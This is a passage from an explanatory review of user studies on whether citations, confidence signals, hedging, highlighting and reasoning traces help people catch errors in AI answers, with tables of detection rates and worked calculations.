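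Sources also made participants more confident when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, their confidence in their final answers averaged 4.92 out of 7 without sources and 5.43 with them, although 68% of their answers with sources were wrong.

### Explanations that contradicted themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, Theta answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. In another, it answered that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas don't either. The third was the explanation about Brazil.

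In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 16.7% of those with consistent explanations. This suggests that some readers check an explanation against its own conclusion. However, the contradictions happened to occur in the answers to three questions and weren't randomly assigned, so people might have caught more errors on those questions even without them.

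The contradictions also raised the detection rate only slightly above the 27% for wrong answers with no explanation. Seven in ten participants accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, even though the explanations were short and required no special knowledge. Most readers could easily miss a contradiction in a longer or more technical explanation.

### Quotes without the AI's conclusion

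Explanations and sources can both contain evidence, but an explanation also argues for a conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evidence works better without the conclusion. Online workers, who weren't professional fact-checkers, judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. They could search the web, and most groups also saw some of the output of an AI checker, which had searched the web, picked out short quotes, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict.

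The most informative results come from the 280 sentences on which the AI checker was least sure, where it was right only 60.5% of the time. In the table, accepting or rejecting an answer means agreeing or disagreeing with the checker's verdict, even for the first two groups, who didn't see it.

| | No AI help | Search results and quotes | Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
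| Workers right when the AI checker was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% | About 45% |
| Workers right when the AI checker was right | 71.3% | 79.3% | 86% |
| Workers right overall | 67.3% | 73.3% | 69.8% |
| Discrimination | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Response bias | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its column. The pattern matches the one in Kim and colleagues' data. Quotes helped workers tell when the AI was right and when it was wrong, while the reasoning and verdict mainly made them more willing to agree with it. Search results without selected quotes made almost no difference (68.7% right overall), so much of the benefit seems to have come from the AI checker finding the relevant lines.

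Workers who saw only the AI checker's quotes did no worse than unaided workers when the checker was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotes could still be accurate and useful when the checker's verdict was mistaken. A worker who hadn't seen the verdict could draw a different conclusion from them.

The benefit disappeared in a later round, when workers from the same pool had more practice. They judged 74.1% of these sentences correctly without help, and quotes made no measurable difference. The AI checker's full output, including its confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Quotes may help mainly by replacing work that inexperienced checkers do badly. These workers also knew that their job was to look for errors, so the experiment can't show whether quotes would prompt an ordinary user to start checking.

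### Do people trust answers with irrelevant citations?

If citations work partly by making an answer look credible, even irrelevant ones should raise trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT, and each participant saw either no citations, one or five. Some participants got links to pages relevant to the answer, while others got random links from other people's questions.

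In a study by Ding and colleagues, average trust was 7.7 with no citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. Their statistical model estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. The ratings varied so much that the 0.13-point increase could easily be due to chance, so the model gives only weak support for their claim that even random citations raise trust. Participants trusted random citations significantly less than relevant ones, so at least some of them seem to have noticed that the random citations didn't match the answers.

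Participants checked citations in about 10% of the answers that had them (193 of 1,976). The citations were small numbers in brackets, and Ding and colleagues counted it as a check when a participant moved the mouse over one to see the web address. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, which could mean that doubt led them to check or that checking made them doubt the answer.

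A larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), provides better evidence that bad citations can raise trust. In a sample representative of the US population, links and citations significantly increased trust in AI search results, even when they were incorrect or made up. Citation accuracy may also have little effect on satisfaction. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), users were about as satisfied with chatbots whose references were less accurate, and they seldom opened any chatbot's references.

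People sometimes rate wrong answers higher but accept fewer of them. When Kim and colleagues added sources to wrong answers that had no explanations, participants rejected more of those answers, even though they thought Theta justified them better (3.9 out of 7, up from 2.8). The links probably impressed most people and helped the few who opened them.

### When the source doesn't support the claim

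The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were unusually good. Real AI products often cite pages that don't support their answers. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) audited AI search engines and "deep research" agents, which search the web at length and write a report, and found that 40% to 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that 30.6% of citations distorted their sources and 27.1% pointed to sources unsuited to the subject. Newer systems may do better, but readers can't assume that a linked page supports the sentence next to it.

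If 30.6% of citations distort their sources, independently of one another, an answer with five citations has an 84% chance of containing at least one distortion. Distortions probably cluster in certain answers, which would lower the share of answers affected.

When an answer distorts a good source, a reader who opens the cited page can catch the error by comparing the two. But if the answer accurately repeats an unsuitable source, such as a sales page cited for medical advice, the page will seem to confirm the error. The reader then has to judge the source itself, which takes more knowledge than comparing two pieces of text.

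Doctors can also misjudge whether a source supports an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After giving an initial answer, they saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the medical texts it cited. They judged whether each text supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the question.

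What the physicians thought of the citations strongly predicted whether they would follow CORA:

| | Judged at least one citation supportive | Judged no citation supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on these judgments was usually sensible. CORA correctly answered 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians judged a citation supportive, and 65.8% of the others. But when CORA was wrong and a citation seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues argue that a text about the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact that settles the question.

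The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't vary the quality of the citations at random. The physicians also judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by it might have been more inclined to see support in the text. The table therefore doesn't prove that the citations caused the switch. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with texts that support them, merely match the topic, or contradict them.

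### Showing the relevant passage

The most laborious part of checking a citation is often finding the right sentence in a long page. An AI product can reduce this work by quoting the passage next to the answer or linking straight to it. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) compared systems that quote their sources closely with systems that paraphrase freely. Answers close to the original wording are easier to verify, but paraphrased answers are more concise and easier to fit to the reader's needs.

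The experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* measured what readers gain from seeing the passage. Irons, Cooper and colleagues showed 162 people AI answers about three news articles on endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. One group had the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the AI's answer. A third saw an AI-written explanation of whether the answer was right, which the researchers had prompted the AI to write as a justification. The study reports overall accuracy and how often people accepted answers. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, the other rates follow from those two:

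| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Discrimination | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Response bias | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Average time for a correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

People who saw three paragraphs told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people with the full article, and took 28% less time. By the previous section's rule for when a check is worth making, one that finds as many errors in 28% less time is worth making at a lower error rate, for example 3.6% instead of 5%. People who saw the AI explanation took even less time but missed most of the errors. They were only slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the explanation mainly made them accept more answers.

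These detection rates are far higher than those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, partly because the task was different. Irons and colleagues' participants only had to compare an answer with a text, and many of the planted errors were obvious, such as a study in Scotland that the AI placed in Canada. The researchers also excluded responses from people who seemed not to have used the material. Their results therefore show how well people find errors when they check, but give little evidence of how many people would choose to check.

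Short passages can also leave out something important. For answers that summarised or listed several points, people given the full article were somewhat more accurate than people given three paragraphs, although this difference could be due to chance. When the paragraphs didn't show whether an answer was right, people may have preferred to reject it, which would explain why this group rejected more right answers than the others.

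In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to mathematics and reading questions. When the AI highlighted the facts it had used from the question, students took 47 seconds per answer, nearly 25% less than without highlights, and correctly judged 84% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones. The highlights tended to make them believe that an answer was accurate. Highlights show which facts the AI used, but the error may lie in a fact it ignored or in how it reasoned from the facts.

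The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also had highlights. Software marked the relevant sentences in every cited text without being given CORA's answer, and the physicians had to rate each text before continuing. They therefore had little searching to do and almost no choice about whether to look. In the 15 cases where physicians abandoned a correct answer, they had the evidence in front of them and misjudged what it proved.

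When checking is optional, the layout can affect how many people look at the evidence. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research suggesting that people engage more with evidence that opens on the same page, for example from a drop-down button, than with links to other sites. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants saw an AI's verdict on a claim, its stated certainty and an explanation, and could click two buttons to see the evidence. A later thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), concludes from that experiment that accessible evidence plays a central role in AI-assisted fact-checking.

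More detailed evidence doesn't always lead people to make more corrections. *PaperTrail* (2026) presents a tool that breaks an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each one with evidence from scientific papers. The 26 researchers who tested it trusted the AI's answers less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited the AI's text about as much. The tool was slow and complicated, which added work for researchers who were short of time.

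## Does it help when the AI says how confident it is?

An AI product can show its confidence in an answer as a number ("85% confident"), in words ("I'm not sure, but…") or by highlighting the passages most likely to be wrong. All three are meant to get people to check the answers that most need it. Real confidence signals help less than the flags in the earlier example if they often don't match how reliable the answers are, or if people can't act on them.

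### Why good calibration is not enough

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its answers at that confidence are right. A model that labels every answer "80%" and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but the labels don't help users tell which answers are wrong.

A second model is also right 80% of the time. It attaches "95%" to two thirds of its answers and "50%" to the rest, and both labels are accurate:

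| Label | Answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First model, "80%" | 900 | 180 |
| Second model, "95%" | 600 | 30 |
| Second model, "50%" | 300 | 150 |

Someone who checked only the second model's 300 doubtful answers would review 150 of its 180 mistakes. With the first model, they would have to pick 300 answers at random, which would include about 60 mistakes. The two models are equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but only the second model's labels discriminate between right and wrong answers.

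The usual measure of a confidence score's discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. The first model's labels have an AUROC of 0.5, and the second's have 0.81.

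In 2026, Shi and colleagues measured how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in two current model families. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had an AUROC of 0.73, and Google's Gemini had 0.68. This means that a user given one right and one wrong answer from Claude Sonnet would choose correctly about 73% of the time by trusting the one with the higher stated confidence. The amount of agreement among three human raters predicted whether their joint answer was right with an AUROC of 0.64. The researchers picked tasks that models often fail, such as detecting deception by an AI, so stated confidence might be more or less reliable on everyday questions.

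Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and a user checks the 200 with the lowest confidence. If the confidence scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, those 200 answers contain about 47 of the mistakes with an AUROC of 0.73 and about 40 with an AUROC of 0.68. A random selection of 200 would contain about 20. Checking the least confident answers is therefore much more efficient than checking at random, but at either AUROC, more than half of the mistakes are among the answers the user doesn't check.

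Developers can improve a finished model's calibration by rescaling its confidence scores, for example by turning every "95%" into "85%" and every "85%" into "70%". This leaves the answers ranked in the same order of confidence, so it can't help a user pick out the wrong ones. Training can change the order, as a later section explains. Shi and colleagues also used confidence scores to choose between a model's answer and the human raters' answer. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would have beaten both the model and the raters by more than ten percentage points. The best rules they found did 0.3 points worse, on average, than always using whichever was more accurate overall.

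### Numbers

Researchers were testing confidence numbers before chatbots became common. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in American census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000. The workers made their own guess and then decided whether to keep it or use a prediction model's answer. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. These numbers closely matched how often the model was right, and all the workers saw the correct answer after each case.

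The workers used the numbers sensibly, switching to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Workers who didn't see the numbers trusted the model about equally in every case. However, seeing the numbers didn't make the workers' final answers more accurate. When the model was confident, the workers had usually reached the same answer themselves, so the number could make little difference. When the model was unsure, they had good reason to doubt its answer but no better one of their own. Zhang and colleagues drew the cases evenly from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%. Even in the lowest band, where the model was right only about 55% of the time, the workers' own guesses were less accurate.

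A low confidence score is therefore most useful to someone who knows something the AI doesn't, or who can look the answer up. These workers couldn't look the answer up. Some of them saw one detail that the model lacked, but it made little difference. Zhang and colleagues measured how often workers switched to the model's answer, not how often they rejected its wrong answers, so the experiment gives no detection rate.

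*When Should I Trust This?* reports a much larger experiment with chatbot answers, in which confidence signals barely changed people's opinions. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw a screenshot of one answer, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a right or wrong answer and, for most, a signal of high or low confidence. The signal was a percentage (85% or 30%), a label, a speech bubble or a change in the answer's wording.

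On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 when the AI expressed high confidence and 3.62 when it expressed low confidence. How the AI expressed its confidence made no measurable difference to these ratings. The gap between right answers (3.77) and wrong ones (3.62) was just as small, even though one wrong answer recommended starting a drug at five times the correct dose.

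The two effects seemed independent, so if every right answer had been shown with high confidence and every wrong one with low confidence, the gap in ratings would have been about 0.3 points, or a third of a standard deviation. People would still have rated most right and wrong answers similarly. But participants saw only one answer each, so they couldn't learn from experience how often answers marked "85%" were right. They also had nothing at stake. Because they rated answers instead of accepting or rejecting them, this experiment doesn't give a detection rate either.

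People also disagree about what a confidence number means. The same researchers interviewed eight AI users. Some took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

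In a survey of 1,000 users for the same project, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence level was one of their least common ways of checking answers. A confidence level shown only on request would therefore reach few of the people who say they want it. The next section covers a law-exam study that also gave participants predicted probabilities.

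### Words such as "I'm not sure"

There is better evidence that expressing doubt in words can help people catch errors. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 online workers answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most workers saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong, with links to sources. For some, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that", and for others, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". Everyone could search the web.

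The rates in this table come from the reported share of final answers that were correct and the reported share that matched the AI's. They are approximate because those shares are estimates from statistical models. For workers without AI, "rejected" means they gave a different answer from the AI's, which they never saw.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Discrimination | Final answers correct |
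|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 17% | 1.3 | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 33% | 5% | 1.2 | 64% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 48% | 2% | 1.9 | 73% |

First-person hedges raised the share of AI mistakes people caught by about 15 percentage points, with no sign that people also rejected more correct AI answers. Response bias was about 1.0 in all three groups with AI, so the hedges seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones rather than made them reject more answers of every kind. The increase in participants' correct answers was statistically significant for first-person hedges but not for impersonal ones. The difference between the two wordings wasn't significant, so the personal pronoun may not explain the gain.

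This result is surprising because the researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one (an AUROC of 0.5). The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check. Workers in the first-person group said they had done their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. In comments, 11 workers who saw hedges said that the AI's doubt led them to use its links, and 13 said that it led them to search. These workers could look for a better answer when they had doubts, unlike those in the census experiment.

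Some of the benefit may have come from general caution. In the first-person group, workers got about as many questions right when the answer had no hedge (74%) as when it had one (76%). Hedges on some answers may have reminded them that the assistant could be wrong about any question.

Hedging mostly undid the loss of accuracy that the AI had caused. When the AI hedged in the first person, people were about as accurate as those who had no AI. Workers without AI drew on their own web searches for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for workers who saw unhedged AI answers. An assistant that was right more than half the time would have caused a smaller loss for hedging to undo.

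Workers who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system (2.9 out of 5, against 3.3 without hedges), and one complained that it was too non-committal to trust. This could discourage companies from adding such hedges, even where they help users catch mistakes. If an assistant hedged half of its answers in everyday use, people might also learn to ignore the hedges.

Another difficulty is that small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

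| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

The rates come in steps of 4%, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase. Still, people treated "pretty sure" and "quite sure" very differently, even though the phrases mean nearly the same thing. A model could match its phrases to its accuracy and still mislead users who interpret them another way.

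### Highlighting doubtful passages

A single confidence level is a poor fit for a long answer, which may contain one false sentence among thirty true ones. Highlighting can show readers which parts to check. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested this on professionals doing realistic work. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) puts the number of participants at 140. All were researchers at Accenture, where Chakraborty is chief responsible AI officer.

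Each participant had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, and could use as much or as little of a ChatGPT draft as they liked. One group saw the drafts without highlighting. A second group saw possible errors in orange and a blue list of things in the prompt that the draft had left out. A third group saw all of this, and also saw text in purple that was probably correct because it matched the prompt and reference sources.

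| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions marked | Likely correct text marked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | No clear difference | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | No clear difference | 61% |

Marking omissions roughly tripled the share of them that people caught. Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong, so a list of them gives readers most of what they need. Also marking the text that was likely correct made people take much longer and had no clear benefit.

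The results for errors are harder to interpret. The group without highlighting missed 31% more errors than the others in the first summary and 10% more in the second, but the article doesn't give the underlying rates. If people with highlighting missed 20% of the errors in the first summary, those without it missed 26%, and highlighting raised the detection rate only from 74% to 80%. If people with highlighting missed 60%, those without it missed 79%, and highlighting nearly doubled the detection rate, from 21% to 40%. The article also gives no false rejection rate, so participants may have deleted some true statements because they were highlighted in orange. People also helped place the highlights, so the highlights were probably more accurate than those of a fully automatic tool.

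Participants in all three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Stackpole reports in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that MIT researcher Gosline sees this as a sign of overconfidence. A simpler explanation is that the highlights marked errors without teaching people to find them. If so, people would do no better on the next draft without highlights.

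Other studies of highlighting measured trust more than detection. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), Do and colleagues tested several ways of showing how likely each part of an answer was to be true. People preferred a version that coloured every phrase by its score. They trusted the model more with this version than with no colours, and found the answer easier to check. But the researchers had written the answers and scores by hand, and more trust in a model can mean that people accept more of its errors. *When Should I Trust This?* summarises a later study by Do and colleagues that had similar results. It also mentions an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. People may have become more inclined to reject answers in general, while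 getting little or no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

#### Explaining what might be wrong

Highlighting may work better when it comes with a reason. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that marks doubtful words, sentences and connections in a long answer and ranks them by priority. When a reader selects one, the tool shows what might be wrong (for example, the answer may contain a mix-up between two locations) and how to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support.

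Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 used each display once, on AI-written biographies or on explanations of historical events or scientific ideas. They had to prepare a text for a teammate and could check only five things in it.

| | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text with no error | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Checked items judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Total time | 29 minutes | 22 minutes |

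With U-Lens, people wasted almost none of their checks and finished sooner. The difference in how well they judged the items they checked could be due to chance. If they judged errors about as accurately as the other items they checked, they recognised roughly 3.5 errors per text with U-Lens and 2.0 with the labels. These figures aren't detection rates, because they leave out the errors people never checked.

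Both displays used word and sentence scores from the same statistical model, so better scores can't fully explain the improvement. Mei and colleagues changed several things at once, including the ranking, the explanations and the size of the marked passages, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The texts came from a small model and all contained several errors. People using a tool like this would waste more checks on text from a stronger model, because most of the doubtful passages would be correct.

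### Do people miss more errors in unmarked text?

Readers may catch fewer unmarked errors if they treat highlighting as a complete list of what needs checking. Several people who used U-Lens said this happened to them. One admitted not reading unmarked text very carefully, and another said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". But a third, when not in a hurry, spent extra effort looking for problems the tool had missed. These comments come from interviews, and Mei and colleagues didn't measure how many unmarked errors people overlooked.

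The Accenture experiment could have answered this question. Its designers left some errors unmarked to see whether participants would notice them, but the published article doesn't report results for those errors separately. It would be useful to compare how often people noticed them in a draft with highlights elsewhere and in a draft with no highlights.

Without that result, a calculation can show how much of this neglect a highlighter could afford. Suppose that readers catch 30% of errors in plain text. With highlighting, they catch 70% of the marked errors but only 10% of the unmarked ones. The overall detection rate then depends on how many of the errors the highlighter marks:

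| Share of errors marked | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|
| 20% | 22% |
| 33% | 30% |
| 47% | 38% |
| 80% | 58% |

Under these assumptions, a highlighter that marks less than a third of the errors does more harm than good. The third row matches the earlier example, in which the least confident fifth of answers contained 47% of the mistakes at an AUROC of 0.73. Such a highlighter would raise the detection rate from 30% to 38%, but about three quarters of the errors people still missed would be in unmarked text.

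## Does showing the reasoning help?

Many AI products show some reasoning with an answer. It may be an explanation written to support the answer, a reasoning trace (the text the model produced before answering) or a summary of that trace. Checking the steps could help readers catch mistakes, because a wrong answer usually has a bad step behind it. But an argument can also persuade people when its conclusion is false. As with citations, the question is whether the reasoning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or mostly makes them more willing to accept any answer, as the explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

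It matters little for catching errors whether the reasoning shown describes how the model really reached its answer. A reader checking a calculation, for example, only needs to see whether the steps support the result.

### Two early experiments

Before chatbots became common, researchers often reported that explanations improved the decisions people made with AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people it advised. So anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their decisions, and always accepting its answer would have improved them further.

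Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. Groups of roughly 100 online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam. Every group that had AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some of these groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text in the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

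People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations brought no measurable further improvement. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw the words behind its answer. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation made people more accurate even when the AI was wrong. People easily spotted most of the AI's mistakes there and learned the correct answer after each review, so they may have come to rely on the AI less.

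Only 2% of the LSAT participants whose comments the researchers analysed described using an explanation to check the AI's answer. The researchers also tried showing the case for the AI's second-choice answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their final answers were not measurably more accurate.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran a similar test with ChatGPT. They split 80 online workers into groups of 16 and asked each worker to judge whether each of 20 claims was true. The claims came from a collection written to fool fact-checkers. ChatGPT explained its verdicts using Wikipedia passages, and was right on 78% of the claims. In the table, rejecting a verdict means giving a different answer from ChatGPT's, even in groups that didn't see ChatGPT's answer.

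| Shown with the claim | Wrong verdicts rejected | Right verdicts accepted | Discrimination | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 61% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Wikipedia passages | 54% | 79% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 35% | 87% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Passages and explanation | 43% | 87% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Arguments for and against | 56% | 73% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With any of the four kinds of help, people told right verdicts from wrong ones better than those who saw only the claim, and the improvements were similar considering how small the groups were. But the explanation made its readers so ready to agree that they caught fewer of ChatGPT's mistakes than people with no help. It was faster to use, at about 1.0 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for the passages and 2.7 minutes for both.

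For the last group, ChatGPT wrote one argument for the claim and one against it. This raised the detection rate from 35% to 56%, but people also accepted fewer correct verdicts. At these rates, two-sided arguments would produce more correct decisions than a one-sided explanation only if ChatGPT were right less than 60% of the time.

When readers who had only ChatGPT's explanation correctly overruled it, the reason they gave most often in their comments was that it contradicted itself. For example, one claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

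Showing arguments for and against a claim can expose a contradiction without resolving it. When ChatGPT argued both sides of the claim that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers by number of wins, it wrote that he ranks third in one argument and fifth in the other. Readers can tell that one must be wrong, but they have to look up the ranking to know which.

### Reasoning about problems that people can't solve

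Palod and colleagues compared five displays on their difficult exam problems, half of which the AI had answered wrongly. Twenty-five people saw each display. The group described earlier saw only the answer. Each of the other four groups saw the answer and one other item: the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1, a summary of that trace, an explanation that another model wrote afterwards to defend the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. Leading AI companies generally show users something like the summary instead of the full trace.

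| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Discrimination | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 42% | 74% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 49% | 66% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Full trace | 46% | 75% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 68% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people told right answers from wrong ones better with every display than with the answer alone. The full trace helped about as much as the two-sided arguments, and people judged 60.4% of answers correctly with either one. The two differed mostly in response bias, since people who saw the trace accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers. These rates don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade without informing, and that only two-sided arguments really help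 people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The conclusion rests partly on what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write that traces and one-sided explanations increased it, but it was highest (47%) for people who saw only the answer, compared with 41% to 44% for the other displays. They attribute the 47% to participants knowing too little to judge an answer on its own. That is plausible, but it means that the reasoning gave participants who saw it something useful.

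False trust also differs from the share of errors that people miss. Because half of the answers were wrong, the two are related by

detection rate = 1 − 2 × (share of answers accepted) × (false trust)

People who saw only the answer accepted 57.3% of answers, and 47.3% of those they accepted were wrong, which means they caught 46% of the errors. People who saw a one-sided explanation accepted more answers (66.0%), so although a smaller share of those were wrong (43.9%), they caught only 42% of the errors.

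All of these differences in detection are uncertain. Each detection rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the gap between any two has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. The gap between two-sided arguments and the answer alone is 7 points. To detect a gap of that size reliably, the researchers would have needed around 800 judgements of wrong answers per display, and more if each person's judgements tend to be similar.

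As with sources and explanations, the best display depends on the AI's accuracy. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would judge 72% of its answers correctly with the full trace and 66% with two-sided arguments.

Some of the benefit may go to people who cannot solve the problem themselves. On problems that participants said they could not solve, they judged 47% of answers correctly when shown the answer alone, 51% with a one-sided explanation and 57% to 59% with the other three displays. When participants said they knew the solution, those shown the answer alone were right 80% of the time, and accuracy was no higher with any other display. Both subgroups are small, especially the second.

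Participants' opinions of a trace were closely tied to whether they accepted the answer. In 57% of cases, they said the trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The published rates imply that they rejected about 16% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones in those cases. When they found the trace unhelpful, they rejected about 78% of wrong answers and 47% of right ones. Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

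### When the question contains what a reader needs

Explanations did much better in an experiment by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Eighty university students, in groups of 20, each answered ten LSAT questions with help from GPT-5, which was right on six and wrong on four. The researchers counted how often students corrected a wrong answer, a stricter measure than a detection rate because students had to reject the answer and choose the right option.

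| Shown with GPT-5's answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5% | 62.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5's explanation | 47.5% | 89.2% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 36.2% | 68.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5's probability for each option | 35.0% | 55.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw GPT-5's explanation corrected more of its wrong answers and accepted more of its right ones. A general increase in trust could not explain both results. They were the only group to beat GPT-5's score of 60%, though they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

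One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains nearly everything a reader needs to judge an argument about it. If an explanation relies on all the managers having approved a plan, but the passage says most did, the reader can see the mismatch without knowing anything about the company. Similarly, people could check the highlighted routes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes against the visible walls. By contrast, the claim about Joe Torre doesn't include his ranking, and a physics problem doesn't state the laws needed to solve it.

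#### Visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. These puzzles also contain all the necessary information, but readers have to translate a written explanation back into shapes before they can check it against the puzzle. In an experiment with 100 students, those who saw a language model's explanation accepted 84.2% of its right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw a probability for each option accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. The differences in correction rates among the groups with AI help narrowly missed statistical significance, and students who saw explanations were no more accurate overall than those who saw only the AI's answer.

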